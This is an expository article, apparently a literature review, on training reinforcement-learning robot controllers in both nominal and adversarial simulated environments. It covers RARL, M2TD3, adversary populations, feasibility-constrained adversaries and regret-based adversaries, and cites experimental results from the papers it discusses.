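# Training reinforcement learning agents on both normal and adversarial environments

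## The problem and the training loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Agents that control robots usually learn in a simulator, since practice on a real machine is slow and sometimes breaks it. The simulator's physics are fixed, and the agent fits its behaviour to them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) give the example of a two-legged walker that learns on carpet and then has to walk on ice. They trained simulated running, hopping and walking robots at one standard friction coefficient and tested them at others. Robots with ordinary training earned markedly less reward when the friction differed from the training value.

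One remedy is to make part of the training deliberately harder. The agent trains in both the unperturbed simulator, called the *nominal environment*, and an *adversarial environment*, where the task is the same but an opponent tries to lower the agent's reward by pushing the robot, corrupting its commands or sensor readings, or changing its physical parameters. Training switches between the two throughout. Researchers have no common name for this method, which appears under robust adversarial reinforcement learning, action-robust reinforcement learning, adversarial curricula and adversarial fine-tuning. Two papers that use the same name may perturb quite different things.

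### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust control, defines it as a tuple $(S, A, p, r)$ consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. In the *RRLS* version of the simulated walker, the agent observes 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of its body parts, and outputs six torques. The transition kernel, commonly called the "dynamics", captures the effects of torso mass, friction and everything else that determines how the body responds to a torque.

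A policy $\pi$ maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Its return is the expected sum of rewards when the agent follows $\pi$ under dynamics $p$:

$$J(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary training fixes $p$ at the nominal kernel $p_0$ and searches for the policy that maximizes $J(\pi, p_0)$. Moving from carpet to ice doesn't change the states, actions or reward, but it replaces $p_0$ with a kernel that wasn't used in training.

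Most of the policy search in this literature uses one of four algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) improves the policy by gradient steps and caps how far each step may shift its action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) restrains the policy in a similar way with less computation, by clipping the objective so that large shifts bring no extra gain. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy that outputs a single action for each state, and adjusts that action in the direction that a second network, the critic, predicts will increase the return. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses a critic, but keeps the policy random and adds a bonus for randomness to sustain exploration.

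TRPO and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from episodes the current policy has just produced and then discard them. DDPG, SAC and TD3 (a more stable version of DDPG with two critics) are off-policy, meaning they store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. In mixed training, an on-policy update therefore uses exactly the mix of nominal and attacked episodes in the latest batch. An off-policy update also draws on older transitions, so the agent can keep learning from nominal experience for some time after every new episode is under attack.

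### The worst case and the average

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the single kernel $p_0$ with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of kernels the policy should be able to handle. For the walker, $\mathcal{P}$ might hold every version of the simulator with a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.1. The robust objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, p)$$

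The inner minimum is the policy's *worst-case return*. If the real dynamics lie inside $\mathcal{P}$, the policy earns at least that much in expectation. The formula gives no bound for dynamics outside $\mathcal{P}$, so robustness there has to be measured by experiment.

Domain randomisation looks similar but optimises something else. It has no adversary. It draws the physical parameters at random from a fixed range, usually afresh for each episode, and maximises the average:

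$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\left[J(\pi, p)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ is the uniform distribution over the set. The range of 0.5 to 1.1 comes from *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses this kind of training as a baseline for a simulated walker, along with a variant that draws friction from a bell curve centred on 0.8.

A policy with a high average return can still do badly at some parameter settings. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, compared domain randomisation with M2TD3, their own method for the max-min objective. On a four-legged robot with two uncertain physical parameters, they scored each policy at 100 combinations of the two. M2TD3's worst-case return was about two and a half times that of domain randomisation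 (4,130 against 1,640), but its average return was about 14% lower (5,440 against 6,320). On a hopping robot with a narrower parameter range, domain randomisation did better on both measures, with a worst case of 3,420 against 2,880. Tanabe and colleagues suspect that the minimum is harder to optimise stably than the mean.

In the formula as written, the worst-case kernel is chosen once and stays fixed. Many adversaries can instead vary what they do at every step. One that pushes on the walker's feet, for example, can adjust each push to the robot's actions, which makes it a stronger opponent than a fixed patch of ice. If the real parameters stay constant through an episode, preparing for such an opponent can greatly reduce returns. On the four-legged robot, M3DDPG, a rival method that assumes the worst parameters anew at each step, had a worst-case return of about −250, while a version of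 M2TD3 built on the same base algorithm, DDPG, reached 950.

The size of the uncertainty set also matters. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out that if the set is extremely large, the policy has to be equally good everywhere and drifts towards choosing actions uniformly at random. The limit on the adversary's strength is therefore part of the problem statement.

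One reason to add nominal episodes is that the max-min objective gives no credit for doing well in easy conditions. If two policies have the same worst-case return and one walks twice as fast on carpet, the objective ranks them equal. Training on nominal episodes as well puts some weight back on the conditions the robot will probably meet most often. Schott and colleagues also raise a practical concern that, under very frequent attack, the agent may overfit to the adversarial environment and neglect the normal one.

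### Two meanings of "alternating"

Papers in this area speak of "alternating training" in two senses, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a study tested.

*Alternating players* means switching which agent's parameters are updated. The agent under training, the *protagonist*, learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen protagonist. The aim is to approach the equilibrium of the game between them without solving for it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the procedure as a practical approximation, in contrast with methods that seek formal guarantees. *Alternating environments* means switching the source of the protagonist's data between nominal and attacked episodes.

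Pinto and colleagues update the protagonist for a set number of iterations, then the adversary, and repeat. The adversary acts in every trajectory of both phases, so training includes no normal episodes.

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, do the reverse. They first train a policy on recorded data, then search for the joint torque distortions that most reduce its performance. They store these distortions and fine-tune the policy, applying them with probability $q$. The policy therefore trains under both normal and attacked conditions, but the distortions don't adapt as it improves, and there is no second player to alternate with.

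Their paper also describes the mixing rule inconsistently. The text gives $q$ as a probability per episode, but the pseudocode applies it at each step. With $q = 0.5$, the value for their hopping robot, applying it per episode leaves about half the episodes fully nominal. Applying it per step switches the attack on and off within episodes, so almost every episode longer than a few steps includes an attack. The *adversarial share*, the fraction of training experience gathered under attack, is one half either way.

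M2TD3 updates the policy and its estimate of the worst parameters simultaneously, on the same batch of data, instead of alternating between them. Schott and colleagues treat simultaneous updating as the limit of the alternating scheme, where each block is a single update. They also recommend alternating periods with and without attacks, saying this can improve generalisation, but they cite no experiment to support the claim. The theoretical paper *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) proposes a protocol that lets agents sample from both the nominal environment and an adversarial one inside the uncertainty set.

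### The loop

A loop that alternates both players and environments looks like this:

```
start with protagonist π, adversary ν, adversarial share α (per episode),
           perturbation limit ε

repeat until the simulation budget runs out:
    1. run π for (1 − α)·N episodes in the nominal environment
    2. freeze π; run it against ν and update ν to lower π's return,
       keeping every perturbation within ε
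    3. freeze ν; run π for α·N episodes in the adversarial environment
    4. update π on the episodes from steps 1 and 3
    5. every few rounds, evaluate π:
         nominal return; return at other masses and frictions;
         return against a newly trained adversary
```

With $\alpha = 0$, no episodes are attacked, so the loop is ordinary training with an adversary that has no effect. With $\alpha = 1$, the loop is close to the algorithm of Pinto and colleagues. Deleting step 2 and using a stored set of perturbations makes the loop close to the fixed-share scheme of Ayabe and colleagues, if $q$ is read as applying per episode.

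The protagonist does not learn from the episodes simulated in step 2. If the adversary needs as many episodes as the protagonist, the loop uses twice as much simulation as ordinary training for the same amount of protagonist experience. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to state whether they hold total simulation or protagonist experience equal.

Methods differ in how they carry out this loop. Pinto and colleagues update the protagonist first, whereas *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries first and then the agent against the updated group. The adversary can also be kept fixed, which takes less compute and keeps training closer to the original environment, but the protagonist can then overfit to that adversary's particular attacks. According to Schott and colleagues, adversarial training classically starts from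 an agent that has already converged in the normal environment, but the original force-adversary experiments started both players with random parameters.

The adversary may also train at a different strength from the one the agent faces. In one implementation of training against a sensor adversary, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) schedules the perturbation limit in the agent's own episodes but lets the adversary train with the full limit from the start. The paper describes the schedule as important for the agent's convergence.

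The designer also chooses the share $\alpha$, its schedule, and its unit. The unit matters because attacked robots fall over, which ends their episodes early. Suppose a nominal episode lasts 1,000 steps and an attacked one 250. If half the episodes are under attack, only a fifth of the steps are, and an algorithm that samples steps evenly from a replay buffer will train on the one-fifth mix.

Step 5 involves two different tests, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) runs both. Every five training iterations, it sweeps mass and friction over a preset range with no adversary present. This measures performance under *unseen dynamics*, provided that neither training environment contained those masses and frictions. At the end, it trains a new adversary against the frozen protagonist to estimate the worst-case return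 within the limit. The adversary has to be new because the protagonist adapted to the old one throughout training.

### What the adversary may touch

An adversary can enter the loop between agent and environment at several points, and three of them dominate the literature.

Perturbed *dynamics* change how the world responds to a given action. The adversary may alter friction or mass directly, or apply outside forces. Pinto and colleagues, for example, let their adversary push on the walker's feet. They hypothesize that errors in a simulator's physics act like extra forces, so a policy that withstands the forces will also withstand the errors. Whether this could hold depends on where and how hard the adversary can push. A foot carrying a load $N$ grips the floor up to a sideways force of $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Lowering $\mu$ from 0.8 to 0.5 removes $0.3N$ of grip,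 and an adversary that can push the foot sideways with a force of $0.3N$ makes it slip at the same point. A weaker adversary, or one that can only push the torso, never reproduces this effect.

Perturbed *actions* change the command on its way to the motors. The agent chooses $a_t$ and the robot executes $a_t + \delta \odot a_t$, where $\delta$ holds one error per joint and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Ayabe and colleagues limit each error to ±0.3 for two of their three robots, so a joint may deliver anything from 70% to 130% of the intended torque. To the agent, this is also a new transition kernel, but only of a kind that mis-scaled torques can produce. Schott and colleagues therefore expect this training to help with imprecise control, but not directly with a changed environment.

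Perturbed *observations* change what the agent perceives but not the environment itself, just as a bad GPS reading doesn't change where a car is. In the formal model from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), the agent acts on a false state while the environment moves on from the true one. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give an example on a small grid, where an adversary repeatedly steers an otherwise optimal agent into a trap just by shifting its apparent position by one cell. The agent used a lookup table, so the fault lay in the policy itself and not in a neural network's errors.

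If a fixed adversary pushes the robot, the protagonist faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose physics includes the pushing. If a fixed adversary instead falsifies observations, the protagonist no longer knows its own state, so a good policy may need memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a recurrent network and found that it could be more robust under attack. Learning to distrust its sensors helps a robot little on ice, where the sensors are accurate but the floor is slippery.

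Robustness depends on how well the training perturbations match the test perturbations, even when both affect the same channel. Ayabe and colleagues fine-tuned a hopping robot on random torque errors. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, it scored 95.8 under random errors but 57.4 under adversarial errors of the same maximum size. Schott and colleagues report work by Erdem and Üre (2025) in which agents trained against one kind of perturbation remained vulnerable to an adversary that split its budget between observations and actions. Robustness can carry over between channels, however. In the tests reported in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a method designed against false observations also ranked first among online methods under perturbed actions.

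## Building and training the adversary

Designers must decide what the adversary can change, how large the changes can be, and how it learns. These decisions determine much of what the protagonist will be robust to, regardless of what share of its episodes it spends under attack.

### What the adversary may change

In Pinto and colleagues' method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary applies outside forces to fixed points on the robot's body but has no access to the protagonist's motors. The robot is simulated in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in most of the experiments in this section.

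| Simulated robot | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers it outputs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 2 |
| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer (three links in a viscous fluid) | Centre of the swimmer | 3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 2 |
| Walker (two legs) | Both feet | 4 |

Pinto and colleagues chose the points where the adversary applies forces by hand, so that it would concentrate on the robot's weak spots. Because the adversary exists only in simulation, it can also do things the protagonist can't, such as suddenly changing the friction. They had the adversary apply forces rather than vary a list of physical parameters because nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from reality.

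In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) used an adversary that adds its own numbers to the protagonist's motor commands. A single adversary of this kind did not consistently help. They conjecture that Pinto and colleagues got better results because they had carefully picked the points where their adversary applies forces. An adversary that acts through the motors doesn't require picking such points, but Vinitsky and colleagues note that it probably can't reproduce the effects of large changes in mass or friction.

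An adversary can also set masses and friction coefficients directly, as in Tanabe and colleagues' M2TD3. It can then vary only the parameters it is given, and the simulator must let the trainer change them between episodes.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses a diffusion model in place of a second player. The model turns random noise into data through many small denoising steps, and is trained to generate whole trajectories like those of the current policy. Each denoising step also nudges the sample towards lower total reward. This distortion is capped, so if training is to concentrate on the worst 10% of trajectories, no trajectory may become more than ten times as likely as before. The nominal environment supplies data for the generator, and the policy trains on the bad trajectories the generator produces. These trajectories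 are therefore only as realistic as the generator can make them, and Foffano and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models can depart from the real dynamics.

### How strong to make it

In RARL, the maximum force sets the adversary's strength. At zero force, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues relate larger forces to a stricter objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction of cases. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller fraction, but only loosely, since no formula converts a force limit into a specific fraction. Very large forces make learning unstable.

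When the adversary outputs several numbers, the limit also needs a norm, a rule for measuring their combined size. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which caps the error on each joint separately. With six joints and a cap of 0.1, all six commands can be off by 0.1 at once. The $\ell_2$ norm takes the square root of the summed squares, so the same cap would allow an error of about 0.04 on each joint if the errors were equal. Adversaries with the same numerical limit can therefore differ considerably in strength if their norms differ.

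A limit can also fail because of where the code applies it. Vinitsky and colleagues clip the protagonist's commands to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's additions to between −0.25 and 0.25 before adding them. If they clipped the sum instead, a protagonist could cancel the adversary's effect by keeping its own commands at the boundary.

Most researchers find the limit on attack strength by trying a grid of values, according to Schott and colleagues, which takes a lot of compute and leaves the strength fixed while the protagonist improves. Their survey describes several alternatives. One method raises the attack strength when the protagonist is doing well and lowers it when performance drops. Semi-competitive RARL penalizes the adversary for larger perturbations, so that it looks for small ones that do a lot of damage. The time-constrained robust Markov decision process limits how far a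 physical parameter can move in one step, so friction can drift during an episode but can't jump from that of carpet to that of ice.

### RARL's game and its two inner loops

Pinto and colleagues model training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At each step $t$ both players observe the state $s_t$. The protagonist draws an action $a^1_t$ from its policy $\mu$, the adversary draws a force $a^2_t$ from its policy $\nu$, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The protagonist receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. The protagonist's expected total over an episode of $T$ steps is

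$$R^1(\mu, \nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right]$$

Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. At the equilibrium the order of play doesn't matter:

$$R^{1*} = \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} R^1(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} R^1(\mu, \nu)$$

Solving such a game exactly takes computation that grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces. RARL instead improves one player at a time:

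```
start with random parameters for protagonist μ and adversary ν

repeat N_iter times:
    repeat N_μ times:                  (ν frozen)
        run N_traj episodes with both players acting
        update μ on its own states, actions and rewards r
    repeat N_ν times:                  (μ frozen)
        run N_traj episodes with both players acting
        update ν on the same states, its own forces and rewards −r
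```

The algorithm keeps only the learning player's actions. Since the frozen opponent is effectively part of the environment, an ordinary single-agent algorithm can update the learner. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO for both players, gave each a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and ran 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other robots.

The second inner loop is meant to keep the protagonist from overfitting to a fixed adversary. Suppose the adversary always shoves the walker's left foot backwards as it lands. The protagonist can learn to carry less weight on that foot, after which the shove does little harm and the protagonist learns nothing more from it. The right foot may be as vulnerable as before. A learning adversary would start to search for another weakness once its reward dropped. Pinto and colleagues compare this to hard-example mining, in which a classifier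 trains on the examples it currently gets wrong.

Schott and colleagues point out another problem with freezing a learned adversary. The adversary trained on states that the old protagonist visited, so as the protagonist changes, the adversary meets unfamiliar states, where its actions may be close to arbitrary. Perturbations computed once in advance, like the stored torque errors of Ayabe and colleagues, can also become less effective as the protagonist's policy changes.

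Updating both players doesn't guarantee that they settle, however. Tanabe and colleagues show this with the function

$$f(x, y) = y^2 - x^2 + c\,xy$$

where $x$ is the protagonist's choice and tries to make $f$ large, while $y$ is the adversary's choice and tries to make it small. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If each player in turn moves all the way to its best reply, the protagonist picks $x = (c/2)\,y$ and the adversary answers with $y = -(c/2)\,x$. One full round multiplies $y$ by $-c^2/4$. With $c = 3$ that factor is −2.25, so the players overshoot the equilibrium by more each time. If both take small gradient steps simultaneously, they spiral in to zero.

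RARL's inner loops run for a limited number of updates, so they don't reach a full best response. Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the problem, but argue that each player still learns in an environment that keeps changing. RARL's protagonist learns about the adversary's current behavior only through the results.

### Searching over physical parameters

M2TD3 gives the critic that information. Tanabe and colleagues add the physical parameters $\omega$, say torso mass and friction, to its usual inputs, the state $s$ and the action $a$, which makes it $Q(s, a, \omega)$. One network can then predict what the same action would earn with a heavier torso, and its gradient shows which change in mass would hurt most. The adversary is a point $\hat\omega$ in parameter space, the current estimate of the worst physics. Both players move at once, in opposite directions:

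$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda_\theta \nabla_\theta J(\theta, \hat\omega), \qquad \hat\omega \leftarrow \hat\omega - \lambda_\omega \nabla_{\hat\omega} J(\theta, \hat\omega)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\lambda_\theta$ and $\lambda_\omega$ are step sizes, and $J$ is the critic's average estimate over a batch of stored states. Since the adversary shares the policy's stored data, it needs no separate training episodes.

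A single candidate $\hat\omega$ can get stuck on one weakness, while the policy may have several unrelated ones. If $\hat\omega$ settles on a heavy torso, the policy becomes robust to heavy torsos but may stay bad with light ones. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. At each update, the policy trains against the candidate the critic rates worst, and only that candidate moves. The algorithm redraws a candidate at random if it comes too close to another or is rarely the worst.

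The critic also has to be accurate across the whole parameter range, or it will identify the wrong parameters. Early in training, each episode uses parameters drawn uniformly from the range. Later episodes use parameters drawn near the candidates, with a shrinking spread. The schedule starts as domain randomisation and gradually turns into adversarial training. It has no separate nominal phase, so the agent trains near the default parameters only when the sampler happens to draw values close to them.

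On the pendulum with uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. With five candidates, removing the rule that redraws rarely chosen ones lowered the return to 541, while removing the distance rule did not lower it. With ten training runs per setting, the standard errors were around 90 to 145, so the difference between five and ten candidates is well within the noise, and even the gain from one to ten is only moderately convincing.

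M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 of 19 tasks. A version built on DDPG beat a DDPG version of RARL on all 19. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the advantage over RARL to updating the agent and adversary simultaneously. But they had adapted RARL to choose physical parameters instead of forces, and its critic didn't receive those parameters. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of update order from that of a better-informed critic.

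### One adversary or several

Vinitsky and colleagues doubted that one adversary would be enough, even if its training went well. Their example is a robot learning to walk east in a wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north at a given spot, the robot learns to lean north there. When the wind is removed, the robot still leans and may fall. Adding randomness to the adversary's actions hardly helps, because gusts that vary independently from step to step cancel out on average. The robot has to experience steady wind from each side, in different episodes, to prepare for both.

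Another reason is that some games have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to some reply, and only a random mixture is safe. RARL searches for a single policy for each player, so in a game like this it has no equilibrium to find.

Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP) starts several adversaries from different random parameters and draws one uniformly for each episode. The protagonist learns from all episodes, while each adversary learns only from its own. The objective contains no term that rewards diversity, but if the protagonist becomes too good against one adversary, another can do better by attacking differently. Mixing in nominal episodes is like adding to the population an adversary that never pushes. In the wind example, this would teach the robot to stand straight in calm air, but not to handle wind from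 the south.

To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and swapped the adversaries between runs. Each protagonist played 20 episodes against its own adversary and 20 against the adversary from each of the other runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary scored high against their own and very poorly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same limit. Judged only by their reward at the end of training, these policies would have seemed robust. Protagonists trained against three adversaries still performed well in nearly every swap. The swap test alone does not rule out that adversaries in groups of three are simply weaker, since each gets a third of the data.

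Vinitsky and colleagues therefore also tested the policies with no adversary and with altered physics. The first set of tests varies torso mass and friction over a grid, which they also used to choose the training settings. The held-out set has eight tasks that give different parts of the body high or low friction. The numbers are average rewards over ten seeds.

| Robot and test | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
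|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs), grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant (four legs), held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

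The benefit of a population of adversaries varies a lot between robots. On the hopper, three adversaries gave 75 to 86% more reward than one. On the half-cheetah, the best population gained about 13% over a single adversary, and on the ant the differences were negligible. A single adversary nearly doubled the hopper's reward on the held-out tasks but slightly lowered it on the grid. Domain randomisation is a demanding comparison because it trained on exactly the ranges of the grid. It still failed on the half-cheetah, where the policy did well at low friction at the expense of the rest, but a different friction range fixed this.

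Adding adversaries doesn't always help. Vinitsky and colleagues found that reward on the hopper's held-out tasks rose up to three adversaries, then roughly declined up to eleven, the most that fitted in memory. They kept the total number of simulation steps constant, so each extra adversary left less data for the others. They suspect this explains the decline but didn't isolate the cause. They also don't know why populations help. The population may approximate the random mixture that the game requires, or a larger group may just be more likely to contain one strong adversary.

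Under uniform sampling, the protagonist spends as much time on harmless adversaries as on dangerous ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) replaces the average over all $m$ adversaries with the average over the worst $k$. Each iteration estimates the protagonist's return against every adversary in the "herd" and updates only the $k$ most damaging. It then estimates the returns again and trains the protagonist against the worst $k$ of the updated herd. The objective is the same as RAP's when $k = m$ and is the pure worst case when $k = 1$. Values in between are meant to focus training on the protagonist's real weaknesses without letting one unusual adversary dominate. The extra estimates require more simulation as the herd grows.

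The paper also analyses how many adversaries are needed to approximate the true worst case. One theorem assumes that they are drawn at random. If each draw has a 5% chance of landing close enough to the worst adversary, 59 draws include at least one such adversary with 95% probability. A second theorem is meant to show that a suitably spread-out set needs only about $1/\epsilon$ members to get within $\epsilon$ of the worst-case return. As stated, it gives a lower bound on the size of that set, which doesn't prove that so few are enough. In practice the adversaries learn, and the paper proves that a learning herd has the same optimal worst case as a single adversary. Any benefit with $k = 1$ must therefore come from easier optimisation.

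Each finished policy faced new adversaries trained against it, which applied RARL's forces to chosen body parts. The hopper's normalised return under the worst attack was 0.84 with herding, 0.70 with RAP, 0.54 with RARL and 0.42 with no adversarial training. On the half-cheetah the figures were 0.52, 0.24, 0.19 and 0.16, in the same order, with large variation between runs. On the walker, herding reached 0.68 and the other three about 0.35. RAP's walker scored only 0.43 with no disturbance at all, so its low score under attack is mostly because it never learned to walk well. A variant of herding that updated every adversary, instead of only the worst $k$, did significantly worse on the hopper.

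A population can also consist of one adversary's earlier policies. Schott and colleagues describe a method from driving research in which the adversary sometimes plays an average of these policies, so that the protagonist doesn't forget old attacks while adapting to new ones.

### How many updates each player gets

RARL's algorithm leaves the two counts $N_\mu$ and $N_\nu$ to the user, and the advice on setting them conflicts. Schott and colleagues say the adversary typically gets more updates than the protagonist in practice. They argue that a protagonist that trains too long against a frozen adversary forgets how to handle earlier ones, and the two players may then cycle through the same strategies. But they also warn that an adversary that changes too fast makes training unstable, which is a reason to use the opposite ratio. They cite no experiment comparing ratios.

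Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied an adversary that replaces the protagonist's action with a set probability at each step, and another that blends its own action into every command. After trying several ratios on a single robot, the hopper, they settled on ten protagonist updates per adversary update for the replacing adversary. For the blending adversary they chose one to one, and reported that small changes in the settings could radically alter its results.

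They also tried the reverse, with many adversary updates for each protagonist update, and performance fell. For the replacing adversary, this contradicts their theory, under which both orders lead to the same value. One explanation they offer is that the protagonist got fewer updates because total training length stayed the same. The other is that a stronger adversary drives the pair towards a poor solution too early.

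Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of an update. In RARL, an adversary update means running a fresh batch of episodes and improving the policy from the rewards. An adversary that starts with random pushes has to learn by trial and error where pushing hurts the agent, which can take many updates. Tessler and colleagues count single gradient steps, and both of their players follow the gradient of a shared critic that already estimates which actions are bad. Their adversary can probably keep up with the agent using far fewer steps. Learning rates also matter, since one large step can change a policy as much as ten small ones.

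Schemes also differ in how trained the protagonist is at the start. In the scheme that Schott and colleagues describe, the protagonist has already converged in the nominal environment, so the adversary has to keep finding new problems for it. A protagonist that is still learning to hop needs most of the training updates itself.

The two recommendations are also aimed at different tests. Tessler and colleagues chose their settings by running the hopper at unfamiliar masses without the adversary. Schott and colleagues worry about protagonists that fail against a newly adapted opponent. An undertrained adversary might act as noise that improves performance at other masses, yet leave the protagonist vulnerable to a stronger adversary. No study has tested these explanations against one another. A fair experiment would give the protagonist the same number of updates at every ratio, then measure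 its return at unseen masses and against a new adversary.

### When the adversary makes the task impossible

An adversary with a generous enough limit can learn to make success impossible. Every action then leads to the same failure, and the protagonist learns nothing useful from the attacked episodes. Tessler and colleagues may have had this problem on the inverted pendulum, where training with the replacing adversary produced a worse policy than ordinary training. One of their explanations is that a strong adversary prevents the agent from balancing the pole. The protagonist can still learn the basic task from nominal episodes.

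A tighter limit is the obvious remedy when the adversary controls one force. It is harder to find when the adversary controls dozens of settings that are harmless alone and fatal together. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, propose to set the limit by outcome instead. In their method, FARR, the user picks a return $\lambda$, and an environment setting $\omega$ counts as feasible if some policy could earn at least that much there:

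$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda = \{\omega : \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \omega) \ge \lambda\}$$

where $J(\pi, \omega)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under setting $\omega$. If the adversary picks an infeasible setting, it pays a large penalty regardless of how the protagonist does. The worst case then ranges only over conditions that a good enough agent could handle.

They illustrate the idea with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from a cabinet. The adversary can hide the bowl in an easy cabinet, an awkward one or a locked one, and the robot loses points if it tries and fails. An unrestricted adversary always uses the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. If the adversary receives a penalty of 500 for using the locked cabinet, it switches to the awkward one and the robot learns to try every time.

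It is hard to know which settings are feasible. FARR estimates this by training a separate policy on each candidate setting and checking whether that policy reaches $\lambda$. The main training uses policy space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that keeps a growing collection of policies for each player. Each round, PSRO plays these policies against one another to fill in a table of returns and computes the equilibrium mixture for that table. It then trains a new protagonist against the adversary's mixture and adds new adversary settings. Lanier and colleagues added three randomly chosen settings per round.

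In Lanier and colleagues' MuJoCo experiments, a horizontal force pushed the robot's torso at every step. The adversary chose the two parameters of the probability distribution that generated the force, and some choices made progress practically impossible. To find which were feasible, the researchers tried 11 values of each parameter and trained seven policies for every combination, or 847 policies per robot. They tested three feasibility thresholds each on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. Across these tests, FARR trained policies with strong worst-case returns over the feasible settings, whereas learning consistently failed with the plain max-min objective. Domain randomisation did well only on the hopper at the highest threshold, where only the milder forces count as feasible.

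The max-min result mainly confirms that an adversary with access to impossible settings will use them. It doesn't show that FARR would beat a max-min adversary with a well-tuned limit. FARR also needs a full training run for each candidate setting, and it finds candidates by random search, which works for two parameters but would work poorly for many. Lanier and colleagues name the search as the main limitation.

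Regret offers another way to avoid impossible tasks, without a threshold. It is the difference between the best return anyone could achieve in an environment and the return the protagonist actually gets. PAIRED, a 2020 method that Lanier and colleagues used as the model for one of their baselines, trains an adversary to maximise an estimate of this gap. An impossible environment has no regret, because nobody could have done better. Three invented environments show how the targets differ:

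| Environment | Best achievable return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild push | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Hard push | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Impossible push | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A max-min adversary picks the impossible push, while a regret adversary picks the mild one because the protagonist has the most to gain there. FARR with a threshold of 300 excludes the impossible push and picks the hard one.

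Regret therefore suits training a broadly competent agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle the hardest conditions it could survive. In Lanier and colleagues' experiments, regret did well on the half-cheetah and hopper at the highest threshold, but otherwise it produced policies that could still be exploited somewhere in the feasible set. Schott and colleagues mention a related proposal from 2026, reward-preserving attacks, which lets the adversary do anything as long as the agent can still earn a chosen portion of the original reward.

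## What each way of mixing optimises

In a training run described as "10 per cent adversarial", the adversary may attack one episode in ten or one step in ten, or one policy update in ten may use attacked data. Agents trained under these different rules can learn opposite behaviour.

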